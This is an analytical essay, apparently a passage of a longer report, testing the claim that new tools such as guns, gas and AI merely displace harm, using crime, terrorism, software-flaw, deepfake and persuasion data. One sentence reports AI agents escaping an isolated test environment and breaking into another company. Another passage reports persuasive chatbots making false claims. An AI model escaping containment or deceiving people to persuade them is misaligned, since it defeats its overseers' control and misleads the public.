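| Share who would otherwise have used the old tool | Old tool twice as deadly | Equally deadly | Half as deadly | One-fifth as deadly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −100 | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| Half | 0 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

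People who say that attackers "would have found another way" are usually talking only about the share who would switch tools. Even if every attacker would switch, a new tool that kills 100 people adds 80 deaths when the old one is a fifth as deadly. If the old tool is twice as deadly and every attacker would go back to it, banning the new one would double deaths.

### Guns and knives in Chicago

In 1958 the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang, who had studied homicides in Philadelphia, wrote that removing guns would prevent few killings, because the offender would choose another weapon to achieve "the same destructive goal". Zimring tested this view against Chicago police records in *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?* (1968).

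Zimring accepted that a gangland assassin without a gun would use another weapon, but he doubted that most killers were so determined. In 1967, 82% of Chicago's homicides grew out of quarrels, and more than two-thirds were between relatives, lovers, friends or acquaintances. In 54% of cases, the police noted that the killer, the victim or both had been drinking. Only 30% of gunshot victims who died had more than one wound, so most of the killers had probably stopped firing with bullets left. Many seem to have wanted to hurt someone or win a fight without having firmly decided to kill.

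The most likely alternative to a gun was a knife, the second most common murder weapon, which people used in much the same kinds of quarrel. From 1965 to 1967, the Chicago police recorded about 6,400 gun attacks, of which 777 (about 12%) were fatal, and about 16,500 knife attacks, of which 391 (2.4%) were fatal.

Zimring tested whether guns appear deadlier than knives only because people who intend to kill choose them. He looked at where attackers had wounded their victims during four weeks in late 1967. About 70% of knife attacks caused a wound to the head, neck or trunk, compared with 56% of gun attacks, which suggests that the knife attackers were at least as serious. The location of a wound is an imperfect sign of intent, since a person firing a gun can easily miss. Zimring therefore also made a comparison that heavily favoured the explanation based on intent. He counted every gun attack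 as serious, but only those knife attacks that left a puncture wound in a vital area, and guns were still two and a half times as deadly.

If all 6,400 gun attackers had used knives, and their attacks had been fatal as often as other knife attacks, about 150 people would have died instead of 777. Zimring warned against such predictions because some of the killers were determined and would have been unusually dangerous with any weapon. He said only that the reduction would probably be "quite substantial". But by his argument, many of the people killed with guns would have survived even if every attacker had switched to another weapon.

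The libertarian magazine Reason (1977) disputed this, arguing that an enraged householder without a gun would "prove just as deadly" with other instruments. It also mentioned a Cambridge University study that had rejected Zimring's method.

In 1972 Zimring compared shootings with guns of different calibres. Braga and Cook (2018), in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury*, repeated the comparison with better data on 511 people shot in Boston between 2010 and 2014. This comparison answers part of the objection about intent, because all the attackers had decided to shoot. Calibre was unrelated to the circumstances of the shooting, the number of shots or the number and location of wounds. Yet the odds of death were 4.5 times as high with a large-calibre gun as with a small-calibre one. Braga and Cook calculated that gun homicides would have been 39.5%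 lower if every shooter had used a small-calibre gun. However, the shooters had chosen their own guns, so those with larger calibres may have been more determined or skilled in ways that were not recorded.

Braga and Cook also describe a RAND survey that asked gun policy experts what share of prevented gun homicides would be committed by other means instead. The median answer was 90% among experts who favoured permissive laws and 20% among those who favoured restrictive ones. If every attacker switched to a knife and knives were a fifth as deadly, 20% of the deaths would still occur. For 90% to occur, the other weapons would have to be nearly as deadly as guns. The Chicago figures make that implausible for ordinary quarrels, though 90% may be about right for carefully planned murders.

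### Suicide and household gas in Britain

In the early 1960s, the gas supplied to British homes contained poisonous carbon monoxide, which suppliers gradually removed. Domestic gas accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales in 1963 and almost none by 1975. Over the same period, total suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693 a year, while they continued to increase in most other European countries (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988, *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*). The total would have stayed the same if everyone who would have used gas had died by another method instead.

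In 1963 there were about 2,290 suicides by gas and 3,430 by all other means. By 1975 suicides by other means had risen by about 260, to 3,690. If they would otherwise have stayed level, that increase is a rough estimate of deaths among people who switched methods, equal to about 12% of the deaths gas had caused in 1963. It leaves out anyone who tried another method and survived.

Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, analysed suicides from 1960 to 1971 by age and sex. Gas suicides fell in every group as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell. He concluded that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary organisations could have caused the change. But suicides by other means generally rose, and in some groups the rise seemed to offset part of the fall. Kreitman's results therefore suggest that a minority did switch methods, although Clarke and Mayhew presented the case as one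 without displacement, the criminologists' term for switching to another place, time, target or method.

Unemployment may explain some of the rise in other suicides. *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* (Kreitman and Platt, 1984) found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicide by other means from 1955 to 1980. This is weak evidence, because two series that both rise over 25 years will often correlate closely even if neither affects the other. If unemployment contributed, fewer people switched methods than the rough estimate suggests.

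The evidence from elsewhere is less clear. Suicide rates rose in Scotland and the Netherlands during the same change in the gas supply. Clark and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, considered whether that rise masked an effect of the change. It could have, because deaths from one cause can fall while other causes push up the total. But the totals for those two countries alone would not have persuaded anyone that the change had an effect.

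Clarke and Mayhew explained the fall by arguing that people choose suicide when moral restraints have weakened and they have access to a means that is neither too difficult nor too repugnant. Someone without such a means may survive until the crisis passes. They argued that the same reasoning applied to crime, and that removing opportunities could prevent even deeply motivated acts. Extending this reasoning from a person in despair to an organised group planning an attack is a large step, because the group has time to look for alternatives.

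### Metal detectors at airports

Before 1973, aircraft hijackings worldwide averaged more than 16 a quarter. American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January of that year, other countries soon followed, and hijackings fell sharply. The economist William Landes calculated in 1978 that without the detectors the United States would have had at least 2.7 more hijackings a quarter, and that their benefits far exceeded their costs. He did not consider whether would-be hijackers had turned to other kinds of attack.

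Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested whether terrorists switched to other kinds of attack when a policy made one kind harder. Using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, they estimated how much the number of each kind changed when a new policy began, accounting for recent numbers of every kind. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose.

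Later accounts of this work give different figures. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, reports 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, almost 12 more hostage-takings of other kinds and 7 more assassinations, so the new attacks outnumbered those prevented. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019), in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, report just over 12 fewer hijackings and about 4 more hostage-takings of other kinds, rising to just over 5 in the longer run. These figures exclude assassinations, and taken alone they suggest that fewer than half of the prevented hijackings were replaced.

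The replacement attacks may also have done more harm than hijackings. Hijackings before 2001 usually caused few casualties because the hijackers wanted publicity or concessions. Gaibulloev and Sandler describe an updated analysis in which terrorist attacks with casualties rose by about 9 a quarter at first and 12 in the longer run. If the detectors caused that increase, they protected air passengers but made terrorism as a whole more dangerous.

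It is hard to be sure that attackers switched, because a model of quarterly totals cannot identify individuals who did, and other events of the 1970s could have increased kidnappings and assassinations. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven with moderately rigorous evaluations. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, their combined analysis of five sets of results on airport security found about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period, with no statistically significant change in the total. Four of the five used data from the same two decades, so the five results are not independent. As with the laboratory trial of novices, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the total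 stayed the same.

Similarly, after the United States fortified its embassies in 1976, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and military personnel outside the embassies increased. Sandler concludes that governments should anticipate this switching, and that reducing terrorists' resources works better than protecting one kind of target because it should reduce every kind of attack.

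Some methods of attack are complements, so making one harder can also reduce the use of another. Enders and Sandler found that airport screening was followed by fewer attacks on diplomatic targets as well as fewer hijackings.

### When people switch

Studies of ordinary crime have found less switching, or displacement, than the airport studies did. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. The evaluators checked for displacement 572 times and found it in 26% of cases, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police. In 27% they found the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the places or targets the project protected. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare the two, the initial fall in crime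 was on average larger than the amount of crime that moved to other places. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, also concluded that displacement after focused policing was "far from inevitable".

Evaluators looked for a change in offenders' tactics, the closest equivalent to changing tools, in only 49 of the 572 checks. They found one in 22% of those 49. The true rates are probably higher, because evaluators may miss offenders who move to another city or take up a crime that victims rarely report, such as internet fraud.

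Planning and commitment explain much of the difference between these cases. An organisation with a political aim, trained members and months to prepare can replace hijacking with kidnapping and still get the publicity it wants, but someone in a drunken quarrel uses whatever is within reach. Similarly, according to the police guide, career criminals and people stealing to pay for drugs are more likely to switch than those who take an easy opportunity when they see one.

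Effort and familiarity also affect whether attackers switch methods. When banks in New York and Los Angeles made cash machines safer in the early 1990s, robberies at the machines fell, and researchers found no sign that the robbers had switched to robbing banks, which takes more effort and different skills. Offenders tend to choose places, targets and methods they already know, and even determined ones need time to learn something new. Switching is easiest when the alternative works in almost the same way. For example, someone who is refused an answer by one AI model can ask another the same question.

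The third premise is therefore most plausible for skilled, committed attackers who already use the old tool. A criminal group that has broken into company networks for years would probably continue without a chatbot, though perhaps more slowly. The premise is least plausible for people who could not use the old tool. In the invented example with 100,000 capable people, none of the 99,000 newcomers could have attacked without the new tool. An average across both groups can hide this difference, as can interviewing only experienced attackers.

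### Will attackers ignore the new tool?

Supporters of the will-not-be-used claim also rely on attackers' preferences, but they expect attackers to keep using their old tools. Olvera applies this argument to biological weapons in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, drawing on interviews with biosecurity professionals. An attacker cannot aim a virus or control when it spreads, and would struggle to hide a programme to vaccinate their own side. For almost any practical goal, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more predictable. By her count, only one bioterrorist attack since the 1980s has killed anyone, the anthrax letters of 2001. AI may make biological attacks easier to plan, but it does the same for bombings and cyberattacks, so she sees little change yet in which weapon an attacker would prefer.

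Most attackers will probably use conventional weapons, but the exceptions may cause most of the harm. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 attackers use conventional weapons and kill five people each, while one uses a pathogen and kills 50,000. That one attacker causes about ten times as many deaths as all the others combined.

Deaths from terrorism are very unevenly distributed across attacks. According to Sandler's figures, 348 international terrorist attacks killed 3,572 people in 2001, and the September 11 hijackings accounted for just under 3,000 of those deaths. All the international attacks of the previous thirteen years had killed about 3,500 people, and none had killed more than 500. Someone who had studied only typical attacks would have badly underestimated the danger.

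However, the hijackers used ordinary airliners, which supports Olvera's point that attackers can do enormous harm without a biological weapon. The anthrax letters killed far fewer people a few weeks later. The 50,000 deaths in the example are an assumption, and anyone who relies on such a figure needs evidence that an attacker could cause that many.

A lack of past attacks may also reflect failed attempts rather than a lack of interest. Hijackers planned to crash an airliner into an Israeli city in 1986 and another into Paris in 1994, but commandos stormed both planes on the ground. A list of completed attacks in 2000 would have suggested that terrorists did not use airliners as bombs. Sandler finds it hard to understand why the authorities had dismissed the possibility of such an attack.

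Olvera argues that attackers weigh a weapon's drawbacks against its benefits, which allows for their preferences to change when a weapon becomes easier to make. If terrorists gave up hijacking because it had become harder, they might well take up something that had become easier. Her reply that AI helps with every kind of weapon is only partly convincing, because the same help matters more for some weapons than for others. Lack of skill seldom stops a person from using a gun, but it has probably stopped most people who wanted a biological weapon. Her reply is stronger if the remaining obstacles are equipment and laboratory practice, where a chatbot's help may be limited. Olvera herself expects that robotics could reduce the skill required, and that economic upheaval could make more people willing to use such weapons.

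Attackers also differ in what they want. A weapon that spreads out of control is a poor choice for a group that hopes to govern territory or win public sympathy. Sandler describes religious terrorist groups that treat a whole population as the enemy and do not seek outside approval. Some of these groups might mind the lack of control less, though most would presumably still want to protect their own supporters.

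The rarity of past attacks is stronger evidence that few people wanted to attack if many people could have done so. Olvera reports two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and perhaps up to three times as many including the private sector. Michael Montague, another biosecurity specialist, estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one technical step is and whether anyone would notice unauthorised work in a laboratory at night.

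If Sharkey is right, thousands of people have had the ability and almost none have used it, which supports David Manheim's point about motive. Giving more people the ability might then add few attacks, unless they were more inclined to violence than trained biologists. If Montague is right, the absence of attacks is very weak evidence of what a larger group would do. At one attempt a year for every 1,000 capable people, 50 people would make one attempt in 20 years, while 20,000 would make 20 a year.

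## Does more of the same harm matter? Hacking tools and faked media

Attackers who would otherwise have used an old tool may attack more often with a better one. The fourth premise of the same-harm claim rules this out by assuming that tools are used just as much as before and defences work just as well. That premise failed for the atomic bomb, which let one aircraft replace 220. Hacking tools and faked media are closer tests for AI, since in both cases AI mostly produces more of what people could already make.

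### How defences depend on the rate, cost and quality of attacks

Defenders plan for the number of attacks they expect. Suppose a company's security team has time to investigate 100 attacks a year. It stops 90% of those it investigates, and half of the rest succeed. With 100 attacks a year, 10 succeed. With 300, 10 of the 100 it investigates succeed, as do 100 of the other 200, for a total of 110. The number of attacks has tripled and the number of successes has risen elevenfold, although no single attack is more effective. If the team had time to investigate all 300, only 30 would succeed.

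Harmless material can overload a defence too. In the earlier example of an office that can investigate 20 reports a week, suppose only two of the 200 it receives are serious. If the staff pick 20 at random, each serious report has a 90% chance of being missed. A quick way to tell which reports are serious would avoid this.

The effort an attack takes protects people who have no other defence. Few criminals will bother with a fraud that takes a skilled person a day and brings in $50 on average, but if software cuts the work to a minute, the same victims become worth attacking. Better-written messages also put more people at risk, because many people can recognise a fraudulent message only by its clumsy wording.

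But cheaper production changes little if attackers are limited by something else. A thief with a million stolen passwords can only empty as many accounts as he has ways to move the money. If a propaganda office writes ten times as many articles, its readers have no more time to read them.

### Software flaws on record and software flaws in use

Hackers had automated tools long before language models. Scanners check many computers for known flaws, fuzzers feed software random input until it crashes, and criminals sell ready-made attack kits to buyers who could not write their own. Someone who argues that AI adds no risk can say that it is one more tool of this kind.

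Mozilla was already using fuzzers on its Firefox browser when its engineers connected Anthropic's models to the existing fuzzing system. They then found and fixed 271 flaws for a single release, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The older tools had missed those flaws, and AI complemented those tools here instead of replacing them.

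Across the industry, the number of publicly recorded flaws more than doubled. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by November 13, while another service counted 48,150 for all of 2025. Defenders had planned for far fewer. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, publishes a yearly forecast that its liaison Éireann Leverett compared to a city planner's estimate of population growth. Its middle figure for 2026 was about 59,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), and by June it had raised this to about 66,000.

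VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase, though some of it arose because two organisations that record flaws had been adding old ones to the list. More importantly, a flaw can be recorded without anyone having used it in an attack. Someone has usually reported it so that the maker can fix it, and often the maker found it. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google fixed 433 flaws in one update of its Chrome browser in July, compared with 11 in a similar update a year earlier, and that its own staff had found 401 of the 433. The total of 100,000 is therefore good evidence that AI finds flaws quickly, but weak evidence that software users suffered more attacks.

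People who doubt that AI has added much risk also point out that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that VulnCheck describes as stable. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's report on the first half of the year, Garrity (2026) also examined 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. A flaw found with AI therefore seems no more dangerous than any other, which supports the first premise of the same-harm claim.

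The fourth premise concerns the total, and a steady share of a growing total also grows. According to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones between January and mid-November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) gives 884 for all of 2025. VulnCheck had therefore added 54% more flaws than in all of 2025, with six weeks still to go. Garrity counted only 495 in the first half of 2026, so if VulnCheck counted the same way throughout, the monthly rate more than doubled after June.

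Other counts differ on how much exploitation has increased. Google's threat researchers found an average of 18 exploited flaws a month from January to August, up from 10.5 in 2025, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). The US government's list of exploited flaws showed no rise by July.

| What was counted | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
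| Recorded flaws | 48,150 in 2025 | 100,222 by November 13 |
| Newly exploited flaws, VulnCheck | 884 in 2025 | 1,363 by mid-November |
| Exploited flaws per month, Google | 10.5 in 2025 | 18 from January to August |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, VulnCheck | 194 in 2025 | About 200 in the first half |
| Share of recorded flaws exploited, VulnCheck | 2.7% in late 2023 | About 1.4% |

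Exploitation grew more slowly than discovery by all these measures, so a shortage of known flaws was probably not holding most attackers back. Attackers need a flaw in a product that many organisations use and that they can reach over the internet, and someone has to carry out the attack and profit from it. FIRST distinguishes recorded flaws from the much smaller number that are dangerous. It told software maintainers to expect roughly double the work, and people who install fixes on running systems to expect a steady load.

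FIRST gave that reassurance in June, and the figures for the summer and autumn weaken it. Garrity also warned that attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so most of the harm from the flaws recorded in 2026 may be still to come.

### Less time to respond

Attackers also seem to be getting faster. By Garrity's count, the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Rapid growth in the number of new flaws may explain part of that fall. Recent flaws then make up more of the pool that attackers choose from, and the median drops even if nobody works faster.

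VulnCheck published flaws in a device that supermarkets use to control their refrigeration. One of VulnCheck's decoy computers recorded the first attempt to use the flaws 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the US national database. No maintenance team could have responded in that time, and faster work would not have helped anyway, because the manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes for the device in March.

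In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, after escaping an isolated test environment. The intrusion took hours, according to reporting carried by Business Standard, and would probably have taken a person weeks. A defence that relies on having weeks to notice an intruder would fail even against a familiar kind of attack.

### 217 fixes and 4,866 further reports

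Finding flaws helps defenders only if somebody fixes them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and software projects access to its Claude Mythos models so that they can find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. On November 2 the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, according to an analysis by Garrity reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

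The figure of 217 undercounts repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that it covers only entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report. By that count, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic (2026) had reported. On May 22, they had patched 97 of 1,596, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026).

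Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers patched about three. Maintainers were working faster, since the patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog of reported but unpatched flaws still almost tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of the backlog is recent reports that maintainers would have needed time to deal with anyway. Some reports are also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, found that 19 of 34 Anthropic reports he had analysed did not describe vulnerabilities.

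VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats these numbers as evidence of hype. Attackers had used two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. If attackers do not want the flaws, a long list of unpatched flaws is mainly a nuisance for maintainers. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which may explain its tone but does not make the count wrong.

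The same ledger can support the opposite conclusion. Thousands of the flaws Anthropic found remain open, and an attacker with a similar model could find them too. Entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. VulnCheck presents this as a failure, but if many of the duplicates came from other researchers, it also suggests that different people with similar tools now find the same flaws. The low number of exploited flaws is reassuring about the past few months, but it would be less so once models this strong are widely available.

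Anthropic has changed its disclosure rules for this reason. People who find a software flaw usually give the maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that such rules assumed that fixes were written at human speed and that anyone else was unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime. The company no longer believes either assumption, and from January 2027 it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will also move from 90 days to 60 and then to 30 by January 2028 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, 2026).

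A shorter deadline limits how long an attacker can use a flaw in secret, but it puts more pressure on maintainers who are already behind. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Stenberg ended curl's payments for reported flaws in January because AI-written reports were swamping his team. Since October 26 the project has handled only serious flaws in private, and people must report the rest in public, where attackers can read them. Curl gave up some of the protection of private reporting because it received so many reports, most of them presumably from people who meant to help.

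### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

A tool that speeds up attack and defence equally could leave total harm unchanged or reduce it. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That is more than the whole public record for the year, so companies must be finding many flaws that never appear in it. Large cloud companies often repair their own systems without publishing anything. Anthropic's public ledger covers only open-source software, so its backlog does not show how quickly companies repair their own products.

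Bobby Holley of Mozilla has argued that a program has a finite number of flaws, so defenders can eventually remove them all. In the guide *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the computer security specialist Rescorla (2026) accepts that this may happen but expects attackers to stay ahead for some time. Attackers have similar tools and can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to write a repair, test it and get everyone to install it. Rescorla also notes that Mozilla had early access to Mythos. Mozilla's success shows what defenders can do with a head start, which most will not have.

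### Turning volume into expected harm

The cyberattack models by Murray and colleagues directly estimate how much damage attackers do, which counts of flaws do not show. They use the four-factor formula first without AI and then with it. The modellers split the chance of success into the steps an attacker has to complete, using a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. The estimated effect of an AI system depends on its score on two tests of hacking ability. A computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total damage.

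The following figures are invented, but they show how such a model works for ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 55 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 24% |
| Chance of then reaching important files | 50% | 55% |
| Chance of then causing serious loss | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
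| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $43.6 million |

Expected damage per attempt rises by 32%, from $100,000 to $132,000. Total damage more than doubles because attempts also rise, from 200 to 330. Someone who compared one AI-assisted attack with one ordinary attack would see only the 32% rise, which is less than a third of the increase in total damage.

In the actual models, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or strong ones more than weak. The totals were significantly higher for an AI system that could do every task in the two tests. Language models used in place of experts tended to predict smaller increases than the human experts did, and the gap widened for harder tasks. Since most estimates came from language models, the results may be too low, though the human experts could equally have been too pessimistic.

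The table treats the chance of success as independent of the number of attempts. That would be wrong for the overloaded security team described earlier, because extra attacks made each attack more likely to succeed. To include this effect, a model would need an estimate of the defenders' capacity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related weakness in older methods of estimating cyber risk, which assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly. An estimate based on last year's incidents can go out of date within months.

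### Faked media in elections

People faked political evidence long before image generators existed. They edited photographs, slowed down recordings to make a politician sound drunk, and put false captions on real pictures from other countries. Those who think AI adds little say these methods already deceive everyone willing to believe a fake.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, tested the claim in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (December 2024). They examined all 78 cases in Wired magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. In 39 of them, nobody was trying to deceive. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. For the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what similar material would have cost without AI, which was often no more than a few hundred dollars.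 One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI. They also cited a count of misinformation about the 2024 US election in which simple edits and miscaptioned pictures outnumbered AI fakes by seven to one.

Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. People share a fake because it fits what they already believe, and a crude one often works as well as a convincing one. Their cost comparison is sound for a few dozen fakes, but it would not hold for 10,000 fakes, each aimed at a different small group, which would cost $3 million by the old methods at $300 each. A database of cases that journalists noticed would also omit fakes that circulated only in private messages. The argument about demand is stronger because it applies even if fakes cost nothing.

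Attempts to detect or label AI images do little to change this balance. Rescorla reports that the best detectors have very high error rates, that people can already remove some of the invisible marks that image generators add, and that open-weight models can produce images without any. He prefers a system in which cameras and publishers attach a digital signature to genuine material, though few devices do so yet. Even if all these methods worked perfectly, they would not expose the old trick of presenting a real photograph of a flood in one country as if it showed a flood in another.

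### Persuasion by conversation

Unlike a poster or an edited photograph, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive chatbots are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part in three experiments, in which 19 language models argued for positions on more than 700 political issues. The researchers compared agreement with those positions between people the models had tried to persuade and people they had not.

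Conversations with a model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short message written by the same kind of model. The most persuasive configuration shifted people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and more than a third of the effect of a conversation remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims. The methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate, and about 30% of the claims from the most persuasive configuration were false or misleading.

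These results count against the first premise, because a conversation with a chatbot is measurably more effective than the written message it might replace. Human canvassers can also hold conversations, but nobody could hire enough of them to talk to every voter. The number of conversations chatbots could hold would matter a great deal if voters were willing to talk. The participants had agreed to take part and were paid, and their conversations lasted about nine minutes. A political campaign would have to persuade people to talk for that long without pay, and those who agreed might already support it. The risk is probably greater if people choose to ask a chatbot about politics, since the developer or whoever instructs the chatbot already has their attention.

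Real influence campaigns have run into the same shortage of attention. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, in The Record, reports that OpenAI banned accounts belonging to one Russian and one Iranian operation in October 2026. The Iranian operators posted AI-written comments on social media that appeared to attract little notice. They had more success with seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

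Both operations succeeded most where they could reach an audience through editors or a plausible institution. AI made the text easier to produce, but forgers and invented experts existed long before AI, and the operators still had to recruit people and win over outlets. OpenAI can see only what its own users do, so its report would not include operations that ran open-weight models on their own computers. If those operations have found an easy way to get attention as well as text, the conclusion would change.

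### Voice cloning and sexual images

A fraudster who imitates a relative's voice on the phone only has to convince one person for a few minutes, not a large audience. Rescorla describes a mother who paid $15,000 in 2025 after a faked version of her daughter claimed to be in legal trouble, and a Swiss businessman who transferred several million francs because he thought he was speaking to his business partner.

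Criminals used to make such calls without AI, relying on a bad line and a frightened listener. The same-harm claim is correct about the type of crime and the loss to each victim. But people have always checked who is calling by listening to the voice, and no widely used alternative exists for a call from an unknown number. Cloning removes that defence. It also gives criminals a reason to target more people, including those who would have recognised a stranger's voice at once. Each additional call can cause an additional loss, since deceiving one family does not make another harder to deceive. Neither of Rescorla's cases shows how often this happens. Measuring the added harm would require comparing total losses from impersonation before and after cloning became cheap, because some of the criminals will have switched from older frauds.

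Fake sexual images also differ from political fakes because they can humiliate the person they depict even if every viewer knows they are false, so a public denial does not undo the harm. People could already make such images with editing software, but it took skill and patience. This probably protected most people, because few of those who wished to hurt a classmate or a former partner had the skill, and fewer would spend hours on it. An image generator removes both obstacles. Its images are no more harmful than an expert's, but many more people can make them, and each new victim suffers separately. The argument that photo editing already did the same harm fails because it doesn't account for the number of people involved, much like the argument in the invented example with 100,000 capable attackers.

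Safeguards on commercial image generators may stop some of these users, who are often less determined than a criminal group. The safeguards will not stop everyone, because open-weight models can also make such images. Detection is partly possible for sexual images of children, but Rescorla regards it as imperfect even there.

### When volume matters

Whether more of the same harm matters depends first on what attackers lacked before. People who faked election images had more trouble finding a willing audience than making pictures, so easier image-making helped them little. People who wanted to make a sexual image of someone they knew lacked skill and time, and AI supplies both. AI helps ransomware groups only in part, because it saves them labour but does not find them a victim who can pay.

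Whether more of the same harm matters also depends on how quickly defenders can expand their capacity. Google can use its own models on Chrome, so discovering many flaws makes the browser safer. The team that maintains curl doesn't have comparable resources, and a large number of reports takes up hours that it needed for the serious flaws. Low-effort ways of sorting reports would help the team more than finding even more flaws.

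A stable success rate in the past is weak evidence that a defence will withstand the next increase in attacks. The security team in the first example would have had the same success rate at 40, 70 and 100 attacks a year, and would have begun to fail only at the 101st. Anyone who cites a stable rate in support of a new tool therefore also needs to show how much spare capacity the defence has.

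## Compared with what? Earlier technology, rival models and rising baselines

The fifth premise of the same-harm claim is that it uses the right baseline. A security team that faced 100 attacks last year may regard 110 as a small increase, even if it faced only 20 a few years earlier.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, lists several baselines AI companies can choose from: human performance on the same task, the technology of an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. A competitor's open-weight model is a special case, because people who have downloaded it can keep it.

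In an invented example, novices who use a company's new model solve 40% of a set of difficult laboratory-planning problems.

| Compared with | Problems solved | How the new model looks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts without AI | 20% | Twice as good |
| Novices with a search engine | 5% | Eight times as good |
| Novices with the company's last model | 32% | A quarter better |
| Novices with a rival's model | 38% | Slightly better |
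| Novices with an open-weight model | 40% | No different |

The company could truthfully report any of these comparisons, though the model looks dangerous next to experts or a search engine and harmless next to the open-weight model. The comparison with a search engine shows how much AI has changed what novices can do, which a government needs to know when deciding how much to spend on detecting outbreaks. The comparison with the open-weight model better shows how much harm withholding the new model would prevent. But a company that reports only the open-weight comparison leaves out how dangerous the situation has become.

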